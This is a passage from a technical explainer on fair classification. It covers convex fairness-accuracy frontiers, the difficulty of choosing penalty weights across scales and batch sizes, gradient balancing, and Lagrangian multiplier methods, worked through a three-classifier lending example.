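Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, prove that each classifier on this ideal frontier can be reached with some value of λ. They use the sliding-line argument for convex frontiers. They assume that the true probabilities have a continuous distribution in each group, that each group includes some people with a probability of at least one half, and that the classifier may use group membership.

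They also show that, for demographic parity, the search for λ never has to go beyond the larger group's share of the population, which is 0.6 in the example. At that weight the cutoff for group 1 reaches 1, so the rule accepts nobody in that group and the gap can no longer favour it. The gap must therefore close at a smaller weight.

For equal opportunity, accepting a member of group 1 raises the signed gap by η/π₁₁, where π₁₁ is the share of all applicants who belong to group 1 and would repay. The same reasoning as before gives the cutoffs

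$$\frac{1}{2-\lambda/\pi_{11}}\ \ \text{(group 1)},\qquad\frac{1}{2+\lambda/\pi_{10}}\ \ \text{(group 0)},$$

with π₁₀ the corresponding share for group 0. The search can stop at the larger of these two joint shares. In the example they are 0.36 and 0.16, so it can stop at 0.36. Because the signed gap never rises as λ increases, Sharma and colleagues can find the weight for a given gap by repeatedly halving the interval.

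Sharma and colleagues estimated the frontier this way on synthetic data, a set of images and Adult. At a given fairness gap, the estimated error was lower than the error of three existing fair-classification methods. A fourth method, MIFPO, gave a still lower curve in most of the demographic parity comparisons. They say this is because MIFPO optimises a different lower bound, which real classifiers may be unable to reach.

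These guarantees apply to the ideal objective, which uses true probabilities and actual decisions. They don't bound the weight for a neural network that minimises cross-entropy plus a surrogate gap, where both terms have different scales.

Even in the ideal case, a convex frontier can have straight stretches. Menon and Williamson give an example in which the features determine both the outcome and the group with certainty. Each further step towards fairness then loses the same amount of accuracy, so the trade-off is a straight line. At one particular weight, all the points on that line score equally, and a small change in the weight moves the solution from one end to the other. When a penalty method jumps in this way, the frontier may have a straight stretch rather than a dent.

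In practice we have only estimates of the true probabilities, but errors in those estimates do not bring dents back by themselves. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data: Score-Based Classifiers for Welfare-Aware Machine Learning* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies a decision-maker who wants both profit and social welfare but has only estimated scores for each. Among all rules based on those scores, including randomised ones, the frontier still has no dents and weighted sums trace it, though it is worse than the frontier with exact scores.

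The same reasoning covers the signed demographic parity gap, because each accepted person also adds a fixed amount to it. Mediocre scores therefore make a lender's frontier worse but don't dent it, provided the lender can use any rule based on the scores and group membership. Applying the formula above to the raw scores may not give the best rule, because a score of 0.6 may not correspond to a 60% chance of repaying.

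### Bounds computed from data

Two recent papers estimate how good a trade-off could be on a given dataset. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, avoid the difficulty of searching over network parameters by working with four numbers: the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR) of each group. Write b₀ and b₁ for the shares of positive outcomes in the two groups. Accuracy is then

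$$\pi_0\big[b_0\,\mathrm{TPR}_0+(1-b_0)\,\mathrm{TNR}_0\big]+\pi_1\big[b_1\,\mathrm{TPR}_1+(1-b_1)\,\mathrm{TNR}_1\big],$$

which is linear in the four rates. The signed fairness gaps are linear too. For each limit on the gap, Chai and colleagues maximise accuracy over all combinations of rates that satisfy two conditions. Overall accuracy may not exceed that of an ordinarily trained network. Accuracy within a group may not exceed the better of two networks, one trained on everybody and one trained on that group alone. This is a small convex problem that a computer solves almost instantly.

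On Adult, the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS and the face dataset CelebA, tightening the limit barely changed the bound for equalised odds but lowered it noticeably for demographic parity. Chai and colleagues conclude that accuracy and equalised odds need not conflict.

The flat curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the bound lets the true positive and true negative rates change freely as long as accuracy stays the same. In Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women have positive outcomes. If ordinary training is 81% accurate for men and 92% for women, a true positive rate of 0.43 and a true negative rate of 0.98 in both groups would give the same accuracies with no gap in equalised odds. The bound therefore shows no trade-off, whether or not any network can reach those rates. The bound is convex because its formulas are linear, so its convexity isn't evidence about dents either.

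Some earlier frontiers came from randomly flipping a trained classifier's decisions. Chai and colleagues also prove that combining these flips with changes to the cutoffs gives higher accuracy at the same equalised-odds gap, if lowering the cutoff raises each group's true positive rate by less and less for each equal increase in its false positive rate. On real data, several methods did better than the older frontiers, so those frontiers were not upper bounds.

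Wilms and Heitz, whose theorem about group-specific cutoffs covers all decision rules, derive an outer bound that no rule using the same features can beat. Its location depends only on how the true probabilities are distributed within each group, so one can estimate it without a good predictor for individuals. For demographic parity, the bound matches the formula above. For some measures that count the harm or benefit of a decision, the best rule may instead accept the people in one group with the lowest probabilities, which many would consider perverse.

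But their claim that the optimal rules are deterministic for any population is too strong, because in Agarwal and Deshpande's example the best rule with no fairness gap has to randomise. Their theorem also covers only one fairness score at a time, which excludes equalised odds.

Wilms and Heitz tested their approach on the Adult dataset. They trained a logistic regression on 5,000 people, without using sex as a feature, and then applied 100 × 100 pairs of cutoffs to 40,222 others. The best pairs dominated the frontier from PF-SMG, a method that searches for fair and accurate models during training.

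Using sex to set the cutoffs does not fully explain the gap between PF-SMG and the ideal frontier. At the most accurate end, the optimal cutoff is the same for both sexes, but PF-SMG was still less accurate than the ideal because its decisions changed gradually around the cutoff instead of all at once. So some of the distance between a trained model and the ideal frontier is ordinary training error.

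### How dents can return

The convexity results assume that the lender can use any rule, or at least any mixture of the rules it has. A developer who must deliver one deterministic network chooses from a smaller set. If two networks disagree about an applicant, there may be no third network of the same size whose error and gap are the averages of theirs, and averaging the two networks' parameters does not average their decisions.

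Hu and colleagues found dents for this reason in networks too narrow for their tasks, and randomising removed them. A larger network can represent more decision rules, including ones close to the ideal cutoffs, so its dents should be shallower. But these theorems don't give the size a network must be.

A short list of finished models, like the lender's, can easily have dents. If the lender can see the scores behind A's decisions, it can create more models by moving each group's cutoff, and may find one that beats B without using a lottery. If it can see only the decisions, it has to use a lottery between models or accept the dent.

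Surrogate losses cause a subtler problem, because averaging two models' scores does not average their surrogate gaps. The frontier used in training can therefore have dents even when the one for true decisions does not. Suppose one model scores an applicant 0.1 above the threshold and another scores the same person 0.3 below it. The sharp sigmoid from earlier, which multiplies the distance by 50, counts the first as 0.99 of an acceptance and the second as almost nothing, for an average of about 0.5. A model that averages the two scores puts the applicant 0.1 below the threshold, which counts as only 0.007 of an acceptance. Menon and Williamson similarly note that even if the surrogates are convex, subtracting one from the other usually makes the training problem non-convex.

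There is little direct evidence of dents in real data. Hu and colleagues' experiment on robot torques is the clearest case, but it involved three prediction tasks and no fairness gap. The frontiers from Chai, Sharma, Wilms and their colleagues do not resolve the question, because they describe bounds or sets of cutoffs, not networks trained with a penalty. Wei and Niethammer warn that penalty methods may find only extreme trade-offs. This could happen with a particular network, but these studies do not show that it is common in fair classification.

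A dent would also be hard to demonstrate. A researcher could use a constraint to train a model whose gap lies between those of two penalised models and whose error is above the line joining them, as B's is. But the same result would occur if training had missed a better network, and nobody can search all the possible parameter settings of a large network to rule that out.

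## Why do differences in scale make the penalty weight so hard to choose?

Even on a frontier without dents, where some penalty weight gives the model a developer wants, the developer still has to find that weight. The definition of the fairness gap doesn't indicate how large the weight should be, because the useful range depends on the units of the two terms, the formula for the penalty and, in a neural network, the size of each term's gradient.

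### Changing the units

Suppose the lender measures the gap in percentage points and leaves the error as a fraction. The gaps of A, B and C become 20, 12 and 2, and A and C tie when

$$0.10+20\lambda=0.16+2\lambda,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\lambda=\frac{0.06}{18}=\frac{1}{300}.$$

With the gap as a fraction, they tied at 1/3. The classifiers are the same, and B still never wins. But a developer who tries weights of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 now gets C every time and sees no trade-off.

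Expressing the error in percentage points as well would bring the switch back to 1/3. But training usually minimises cross-entropy, which has no upper limit and isn't a rate, so no choice of units makes it directly comparable with the gap. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a penalty weight therefore has no meaning on its own and no obvious starting value, and that a weight that works for one network or task may fail on another. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) penalises distance covariance, a measure of statistical dependence between predictions and protected attributes. The size of the distance covariance varies between datasets even when the input features are standardised, so the developer has to choose a new range of weights for each one.

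### Changing the shape of the penalty

A change of units affects which weights are useful but not which models they can select. A non-linear change can affect both. If the lender penalises the cube of the gap, the penalties for A, B and C are 0.008, 0.001728 and 0.000008. B then beats A when

$$\lambda>\frac{0.14-0.10}{0.008-0.001728}\approx6.4,$$

and it beats C when

$$\lambda<\frac{0.16-0.14}{0.001728-0.000008}\approx11.6.$$

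B wins for every weight between these values, although it never wins when the penalty uses the plain gap. B's gap is 60% of A's, but its cube is only 22% of A's, so cubing greatly lowers B's penalty relative to A's. Squaring the gap would not be enough, because B would need a weight above 1.56 to beat A and below 1.43 to beat C.

In gradient training, the cubed penalty becomes very weak as the gap G shrinks, because the slope of G³ is 3G² times the slope of G. With λ = 10, it acts like a plain penalty with a weight of 1.2 when the gap is 0.20, but only 0.012 when the gap is 0.02. Shrinking an already small gap much further would take a very large λ.

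If the lender minimises log L + λ log G instead, units no longer matter. Multiplying the gap by 100 only adds a constant to the total, so A and C tie at about λ = 0.20 in any units. But the dent in the frontier gets deeper. To be chosen, B would now need a weight both above 0.66 to beat A and below 0.07 to beat C, compared with 0.5 and 0.2 originally. The logarithm of the gap also falls without limit as the gap approaches zero. A classifier that accepts everybody has no gap, so it would beat A, B and C at any positive weight, however many bad loans it made.

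Logarithms are safer when no loss can reach zero, which is usually the case when one network learns several prediction tasks. *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (Ban and Ji, 2024), where "fair" refers to tasks and not people, reports results for both kinds of sum. On 11 properties of molecules measured on different scales, a network trained on the plain sum of losses did 178% worse on average than networks trained on one task each, while a network trained on the sum of logarithms did 78% worse. On 40 yes-or-no questions about faces, where the losses are all of the same kind, the network trained on logarithms did slightly worse than the one trained on the plain sum. It was 7% worse than separate networks, compared with 4% for the plain sum.

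### Steep terms and small batches

Gradient training changes the parameters in small steps,

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big(\nabla L+\lambda\nabla G\big),$$

where η is the step size. If λ∇G is much longer than ∇L, the step follows the penalty almost exactly and the main loss hardly affects it; if it is much shorter, the penalty does almost nothing. With unlimited steps the smaller term might still have its effect, but training stops long before that.

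Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, showed the effect of scale by training one network on two artificial regression tasks. The tasks had the same form, but the correct outputs of one were 100 times larger, which made its squared loss about 10,000 times larger. With equal weights, the larger loss kept the network from learning the task with smaller outputs.

Sharpening a fairness surrogate can change the scale of its gradient without changing its value much. For a person at the decision threshold, the ordinary sigmoid has a slope of 0.25, while the sharper version from earlier, which multiplies the distance from the threshold by 50, has a slope of 12.5. For somebody 0.5 away from the threshold, the ordinary sigmoid's slope is still about 0.24, but the sharper one is practically flat. *fairret* (2023), which presents a library of fairness penalties, describes this as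 a trade-off between imitating real decisions closely and having useful gradients. Because the gradients change, a developer who sharpens the surrogate also has to tune λ again.

Networks usually train on small random batches of data, which adds another problem because the gap estimated on a batch is too large on average. If a classifier accepts exactly half of each group, its true gap is zero, but the acceptance rates differ by 14 percentage points on average in batches with 16 people from each group, and by about 2.5 points with 512 from each. Taking the absolute value removes the sign of these chance differences, so they don't cancel out over many batches as they would in the signed gap.

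Very small batches may not contain every group. In an experiment with an unfair classifier, *fairret* reports that the average penalty over batches came close to its value on the full data once batches reached about 1,024 people. Batches used in practice are not always that large. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of methods that intervene during training, used batches of 1,024 for Adult but only 32 for COMPAS.

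The evidence on how much harm small batches do is mixed. In *Metrizing Fairness* (2022), training with the biased estimates converged quickly to a poor model with batches of 4, and slowly to a good one with batches of 50. In *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021), three existing methods could not beat a naive baseline on Adult with a batch size of 1. The paper's own penalty, rewritten as an average over individuals so that batches give unbiased gradients, did almost as well with batches of 4 as with the full data. Both papers were making the case for their own unbiased methods. *FairGrad* (2022), which adjusts group weights according to the gap on the current batch, learned a fair model on CelebA at every batch size tested, though larger batches gave slightly steadier results. Some methods therefore work with small batches, but small batches inflate the penalty,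 so a λ that suits one batch size may not suit another.

### What tuning costs

If training always found the true minimum, raising λ could never widen the gap. Suppose θ₁ minimises the total for λ₁ and θ₂ minimises it for a larger weight λ₂. Write L₁, G₁, L₂ and G₂ for their losses and gaps. Then

$$L_1+\lambda_1G_1\le L_2+\lambda_1G_2\quad\text{and}\quad L_2+\lambda_2G_2\le L_1+\lambda_2G_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(G₂ − G₁) ≤ 0, so G₂ is no larger than G₁. A developer with a target can therefore search for the weight by bisection, starting with one weight that is too small and one that is too large, and repeatedly halving the interval between them. Sharma and colleagues use bisection on the ideal frontier.

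Ramirez and colleagues tried this with network size instead of fairness, using a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The penalty was the share of the network's connections that remained active, and the target was at most 50%, with a tolerance of one percentage point.

| Training run | Penalty weight | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
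| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Bisection took seven complete training runs of about eight minutes each, or about an hour in total, for a very small network. The total time grows in proportion to the length of each run, which can be days for other networks. Ramirez and colleagues add that overshooting the target can hurt performance, but this experiment doesn't show that, because accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in all seven runs. Bisection also needs a target that some weight can reach, so it would never find B.

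In a second experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values of the penalty weight λ: zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100, each a little more than twice the one before. None brought the average close to 70%. The 14 values up to λ = 1 left it between 50% and 54%, and the six from λ = 2.15 upward raised it to 75% or more. At 75%, the classifier was right on 74% of the points, but it could have been right on 84% with an average of 70%.

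Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might well contain a suitable weight in that interval. It probably would, because a method that adjusts the weight during training met the target with a final weight of 1.83. The sweep is therefore evidence that suitable weights are hard to find, not that none exist.

In real training, a larger weight can also widen the gap. Han and colleagues found that larger weights usually gave smaller gaps, but not for adversarial debiasing, in which a second network is trained to predict each person's group from the first one's output. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), the demographic parity gap on Adult was smallest at a weight of 0.05 and clearly larger at 0.1. That can't happen at exact minima of the penalised objective if the penalty is the gap itself, measured on the same data. Here the penalty was a surrogate, the network's training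 was inexact, and the researchers measured the gap on test data, any of which could be the cause. Bisection can fail to find the right weight when the gap rises and falls like this.

The criterion for choosing among the trained models matters too. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, a 2025 attempt to repeat a study of fairer image-and-text models, describes searches over weights from 0.0000001 to 1, from 0.5 to 10 and from 100 to 1,000. The searches had 24 hours, enough for between 41 and 150 trials. The best trial was the one with the highest AUC, a measure of predictive performance, and it had a weight of 0.07. Choosing models this way does not favor a strong fairness penalty. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) takes the view that the trade-off often leaves no objective way to tune the weight, and instead compares models trained with 20 weights from 0 to 0.95.

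Penalizing several gaps makes the search much longer, because their weights interact. Trying 20 weights for one gap takes 20 runs, but trying every combination of 20 weights for two gaps takes 400. Researchers save some effort by tuning the network's other settings once, with λ = 0, and reusing them for every weight. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* does this and acknowledges that those settings may not be the best ones when the penalty is applied, so part of the accuracy lost at high weights may come from poor tuning.

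### How far the ranges differ

Published experiments show that a penalty's weight indicates little about its strength. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) and *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) list the weights used in their experiments.

| Penalty | Weights tried | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average scores | 0.2 to 4 | Han and colleagues |
| Gap in average scores | 0.5 to 10 | *Towards Responsible AI* |
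| HSIC, a measure of dependence | 50 to 1,000 | Han and colleagues |
| HSIC | 10 to 500 | *Towards Responsible AI* |
| Mutual information | 0.01 to 0.5 | *Towards Responsible AI* |
| Covariance | 0.01 to 100 | *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* |
| MMD, a distance between distributions | 0.1 to 1,000,000 | *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* |
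| Adversary's loss | 0.001 to 0.1 | *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* |
| Cauchy–Schwarz divergence | 0.0001 to 0.1 | *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* |

In the benchmark by Han and colleagues, the range of penalty weights for HSIC starts and ends 250 times higher than the range for the plain gap. This is plausible because HSIC can be much smaller than the gap. In its simplest form, HSIC is the square of the covariance between a person's score and their group. With two groups of equal size, the covariance is a quarter of the gap in average scores. A gap of 0.20 therefore gives a covariance of 0.05 and an HSIC of 0.0025, which is 80 times smaller than the gap. For a gap of 0.02, HSIC is 800 times smaller. The larger weights mostly make up for this difference, but they can't do so at every gap because HSIC varies with the square of the gap.

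*Towards Responsible AI* settled on a weight of 1 for the plain gap, 100 for HSIC and 0.06 for mutual information, but cautions that these weights can't be meaningfully compared because the penalties have different dimensions. The two sources that used the plain gap chose similar ranges of weights, as did the two that used HSIC, so earlier work can be a rough guide for developers using the same penalty on similar data.

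### Rescaling each objective

One remedy is to put both terms on a scale from 0 to 1 before weighting them. Wei and Niethammer subtract the smallest observed value and divide by the observed range:

$$\tilde L(\theta)=\frac{L(\theta)-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}},\qquad \tilde G(\theta)=\frac{G(\theta)-G_{\min}}{G_{\max}-G_{\min}}.$$

For the lender's classifiers, the errors run from 0.10 to 0.16 and the gaps from 0.02 to 0.20. After rescaling, A has an error of 0 and a gap of 1, B has an error of 0.67 and a gap of 0.56, and C has an error of 1 and a gap of 0. A and C tie at λ = 1, whatever the original units. B still never has the lowest weighted sum at any λ, because the rescaling is linear.

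The lender can see the exact range because it has only three classifiers. For a neural network, Wei and Niethammer estimate the range from two preliminary training runs, one for accuracy alone and one for fairness alone. For each objective, they record the smallest and largest values on any batch during the run that trains for it.

These extremes are unreliable, partly because the early measurements come from a network that has learned almost nothing. If the observed errors ran from 0.10 to 0.50 because the network's first predictions were random, C's rescaled error would be 0.15 instead of 1, and the switch from A to C would move from λ = 1 to λ = 0.15. Each extreme also depends on a single batch, and batch gaps are noisy. One batch with a gap of 0.56 would triple the gap's range and move the switch from λ = 1 to λ = 3. Training for longer, or on smaller batches, makes such an outlier more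 likely.

The fairness-only run may also never have a gap as large as A's. An untrained network often gives everyone similar scores, so its gap can be small from the start, and training then reduces it further. Taking the largest gap from the most accurate model would be more natural. Even so, neither preliminary run finds a true minimum, and repeating either one from another random start would give somewhat different limits.

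Rescaling still helps find the right order of magnitude, and spacing the weights evenly on a logarithmic scale makes the search less dependent on rescaling. The weights 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 fall on both sides of the switch from A to C whether the lender uses fractions or percentage points. Wei and Niethammer space their weights roughly this way to avoid clumps of similar models. But a logarithmic grid can still skip the weights of interest, as the sweep with the 70% target did.

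### Balancing the gradients

GradNorm adjusts the weights during training so that no term's gradient drowns out the others. At each step it computes the length of each weighted gradient, usually for the last layer that the tasks share, and compares it with a target:

$$\big\|w_i\nabla L_i\big\|\;\to\;\bar g\,r_i^{\,\alpha}.$$

Here wᵢ is the weight of term i and ḡ is the average gradient length over all terms. The number rᵢ is the term's current loss divided by its starting loss, then divided by the average of that ratio over all terms. A term that has made little progress has a large rᵢ and gets a longer gradient. The algorithm moves the weights towards these targets and then rescales them to keep their sum constant.

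In the experiment where one task's outputs were 100 times larger, GradNorm raised the weight of the task with smaller outputs and improved overall performance on test data. Chen and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of rooms to estimate depth, label objects and find the orientation of surfaces. GradNorm reduced the error on all three tasks compared with equal weights. On surface orientation, for example, the error fell from 0.192 to 0.174. In one setup, GradNorm added only about 5% to the training time. Users must still choose one setting, the exponent α, which was 0.12 in the artificial example and 1.5 for the photographs.

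GradNorm did better than a simpler scheme that weights each task by roughly 1 divided by its current loss, which has the same effect on the gradient as taking the logarithm of each loss. As the losses fell, those weights grew too large too quickly, and training deteriorated. The problem would be worse for a fairness gap that is meant to reach zero, because 1 divided by the gap grows without limit.

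Gradient balancing is less suited to a fairness penalty than to several prediction tasks, because its progress measure divides by the starting value, which may be close to zero for an untrained network's fairness gap. Switching the penalty on later would help. *fairret* leaves it off for the first 20 of 100 epochs so that the network can learn something before the penalty applies.

A deeper difficulty is that equal gradients don't identify a trade-off. When training on L + λG settles, the total gradient is zero, so

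$$\nabla L=-\lambda\nabla G\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\nabla L\|=\lambda\|\nabla G\|.$$

The two weighted gradients are then equally long for every λ. With α = 0, an accurate model with a large gap and a less accurate one with a small gap therefore meet GradNorm's targets equally well, and the final model depends on the path training took. Making all tasks progress at similar rates is a sensible goal in itself in multi-task learning, but a lender has no particular reason to want its error and its gap to fall at similar rates.

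Even for prediction tasks, adaptive methods may help mainly by shortening the search for weights. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that well-chosen fixed weights could match adaptive methods on a range of language and vision tasks. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) adds that gradient-based methods need a lot of memory in large networks. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches. They found that fixed weights that perform well tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in size, and they use gradient measurements to choose the weights without a compute-intensive search. A lender could start with a weight chosen this way, then raise or lower it after measuring the resulting model's error and gap.

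## How can training find the multiplier by itself?

A developer who knows the largest acceptable gap, the violation threshold ε, does not have to guess which penalty weight produces it. Training can start with a weight of zero, raise it while the gap exceeds ε, and lower it while the gap is below ε. A weight that training adjusts this way is called a multiplier.

### The Lagrangian game

The method starts from a function called the Lagrangian:

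$$\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)=L(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(G(\theta)-\varepsilon\big),\qquad\lambda\ge 0.$$

For a given model, consider which λ makes this function largest. If the model's gap exceeds ε, the bracket is positive and the function grows with λ without end. If the gap is within the limit, the largest value is the main loss itself, at λ = 0. So a model that keeps this worst case as low as possible must meet the limit, provided some model can, and must have the lowest loss among those that do. The problem

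$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)$$

therefore has the same solution as the constrained problem. Researchers treat it as a game between two players, one choosing θ to lower the Lagrangian and the other choosing λ to raise it.

In training, the players take turns making small gradient steps:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(G(\theta)-\varepsilon)\big),\qquad\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,\big(\nabla L(\theta)+\lambda\nabla G(\theta)\big).$$

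The step for θ is the same as with a fixed penalty. The step for λ uses only the gap, which training has already computed. In two experiments by Ramirez and colleagues, adjusting the multiplier made training 1.6% and 5.2% slower than using a fixed penalty.

If the game settles at a solution with λ above zero, λ is the price of tightening the limit. At such a point ∇L = −λ∇G, so a small change in θ that narrows the gap by δ raises the loss by λδ. Writing L*(ε) for the lowest loss available within the limit, this means

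$$\lambda^*=-\frac{dL^*}{d\varepsilon}.$$

In the cosine example, L*(ε) = √(1 − ε²), and the negative of its derivative is the multiplier found earlier, ε/√(1 − ε²). At ε = 0.6 the multiplier is 0.75, so tightening the limit to 0.59 should raise the loss by about 0.0075. The actual increase is 0.0074. This kind of estimate is accurate only for small changes. Tightening the limit to zero raises the loss by 0.2, not 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

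### The lender's game never settles

Suppose the lender plays this game with its three classifiers, a limit of ε = 0.15 and a step size of 1 for λ. In each round it picks the classifier with the lowest L + λG, which is A when λ is below 1/3 and C when λ is above 1/3. A's gap is 0.05 over the limit, so picking A raises λ by 0.05. C's gap is 0.13 under the limit, so picking C lowers λ by 0.13.

| Rounds | λ in each round | Classifier |
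|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0, 0.05, 0.10, …, 0.30 | A |
| 8 | 0.35 | C |
| 9–11 | 0.22, 0.27, 0.32 | A |
| 12 | 0.37 | C |
| 13–14 | 0.24, 0.29 | A |
| 15 | 0.34 | C |

The game repeats forever, with λ cycling between 0.21 and 0.38 every 18 rounds. A smaller step size would keep λ closer to 1/3 but would not stop the switching.

The lender gets a bad result if it keeps the last classifier. In 13 of the 18 rounds, that classifier is A, which breaks the limit. In the other five, it is C, which meets the limit with an error of 0.16, although B would meet it with an error of 0.14.

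The whole run is more useful than its last round. Because λ stays in a bounded range, its rises and falls must balance in the long run. If a is the share of rounds in which the lender picks A, then

$$0.05\,a=0.13\,(1-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{0.13}{0.18}\approx0.72.$$

A classifier drawn at random from the rounds of the cycle is therefore A 72% of the time and C 28% of the time. The expected gap is exactly 0.15 and the expected error is about 0.117. This is the same mixture as in the discussion of randomised classifiers, and no penalty weight could set its proportions.

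The game cannot settle on B. B's gap is within the limit, so λ would fall towards zero, and A would then have a lower total. Now suppose the λ player chooses first and the lender replies with the best single classifier. The highest total the λ player can guarantee is 0.10 + 0.05/3 ≈ 0.117, at λ = 1/3. The best single classifier within the limit has an error of 0.14. The difference of 0.023 is the *duality gap*. When the duality gap is positive, at least one player can do better by changing its choice, whichever single model and multiplier are paired.

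If the lender can use mixtures, both numbers are 0.117 and the duality gap disappears. The gap is also zero in convex problems, under general conditions. According to *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, non-convex problems resemble the lender's game in that training may oscillate between solutions without converging, and an equilibrium exists once each player can randomise.

### Retraining on reweighted data

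*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* builds a general method on this game. The method relies on the fact that, for a fixed λ, finding the best model is ordinary classification with errors weighted differently for different people.

Suppose again that group 1 makes up 60% of applicants and group 0 makes up 40%, and let λ = 0.096. Each wrong decision adds 1 to the loss. Accepting a member of group 1 also widens the signed gap, which adds λ/0.6 = 0.16, while accepting a member of group 0 narrows it, which subtracts λ/0.4 = 0.24.

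| Applicant | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Group 0, repaid | 1 | −0.24 | 1.24 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Each person's training weight is the difference between the cost of accepting them and the cost of rejecting them. The method works with any standard learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples, including logistic regression and decision trees. If λ rose above 0.4, accepting a defaulter in group 0 would cost less than rejecting them, and the method would relabel them as someone to accept. For equalised odds, the adjustment also depends on whether the person repaid. The method needs group membership only during training, which is an advantage over group-specific cutoffs, which need it for every decision.

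To limit the gap in both directions, the method uses two constraints, each with its own multiplier. (It compares each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate. With two equally large groups, a limit of 0.05 therefore allows a gap of 0.10 between them.) The multipliers follow

$$\lambda_k=B\,\frac{e^{s_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where s_k is the running total of violations of constraint k, times a step size. A larger total gives a larger multiplier, but their sum always stays below B.

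With λ capped at B, breaking a limit by v adds at most Bv to the Lagrangian. Ignoring the constraint could lower the error by as much as 1, so violations of around 1/B can remain. B can also be much too small. If the lender capped λ at 0.2, for example, A would win every round.

After each round, the algorithm averages the play so far and calculates how much either player could still gain by changing its choice. It stops when this amount falls below a chosen tolerance ν. The resulting randomised classifier is guaranteed to have an error at most 2ν above the best possible and to break each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. Both bounds also have terms for sampling error, which shrink with more data.

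With B = 100 and ν = 0.01, the guarantee allows two percentage points of extra error and about one point of violation. For demographic parity with two groups, the number of rounds needed is at most

$$\frac{16B^2\ln5}{\nu^2}\approx2.6\ \text{billion},$$

and each round trains a new classifier. This is a worst case, and the algorithm can stop much earlier. But the bound offers little assurance about short runs, and the version in AIF360, a fairness software toolkit, has a default limit of 50 rounds. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction*, a guide to the method, convergence can be slow and sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

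The paper tested the method on four datasets, with limits from 0.001 to 0.1. On test data, the method matched or beat three older approaches, within statistical uncertainty. Most of the approaches greatly reduced unfairness with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was a Dutch census dataset, where the error rose most in relative terms.

The paper offers a simpler variant for developers who need a deterministic classifier. It tries a grid of multipliers and keeps one of the resulting models. This is a sweep over fixed penalties, so it could never return B. Still, its test results were very close to the randomised classifier's, which suggests that any dents in those frontiers were shallow. The grid is practical only for a few groups, because with four it already has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds.

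### Using the true rate for the multiplier

The guarantee assumes that every round finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. Logistic regression and neural networks minimise a smooth loss instead, and training them by gradient also requires a surrogate for the fairness gap. If the surrogate replaces the gap in the multiplier's update too, the multiplier enforces the limit on the surrogate instead of the true gap. For example, if the limit ε is 0.15, the true gap is 0.12 and the surrogate is 0.25, the multiplier keeps rising even though the model already meets the limit.

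Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, observed that only the step for θ needs a slope. The step for λ needs the value of the gap, which a program can find by counting decisions. In simplified form, with G̃ as the surrogate, their *proxy-Lagrangian* method is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,\big(\nabla L+\lambda\nabla\tilde G\big),\qquad\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(G-\varepsilon)\big).$$

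The surrogate tells training in which direction to change the model, and the true gap determines how strongly to push.

Since the players now use different functions, one player's gain is no longer the other's loss, and the usual theory of zero-sum games doesn't apply. Cotter and colleagues use a more elaborate update for the multipliers and prove a weaker guarantee. A random mixture of the models from the run nearly satisfies the true constraints, and its error is nearly as low as that of the best model that satisfies the surrogate constraints. Fewer models satisfy the surrogate constraints than the true ones, so the accuracy guarantee is no better than if both players used the surrogate. For gradient training, the proof also assumes that the main loss and the surrogates are convex.

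They also made the mixtures smaller. A run can leave hundreds of models, which would be awkward to deploy as neural networks. Given the loss Lₜ and gap Gₜ of each saved model, one can choose its probability pₜ by solving

$$\min_p\ \sum_t p_tL_t\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_t p_tG_t\le\varepsilon,\quad\sum_t p_t=1,\quad p_t\ge0.$$

This is a linear program, and with m constraints it has a best solution that uses at most m + 1 models. The lender has one constraint and needs two models, A and C.

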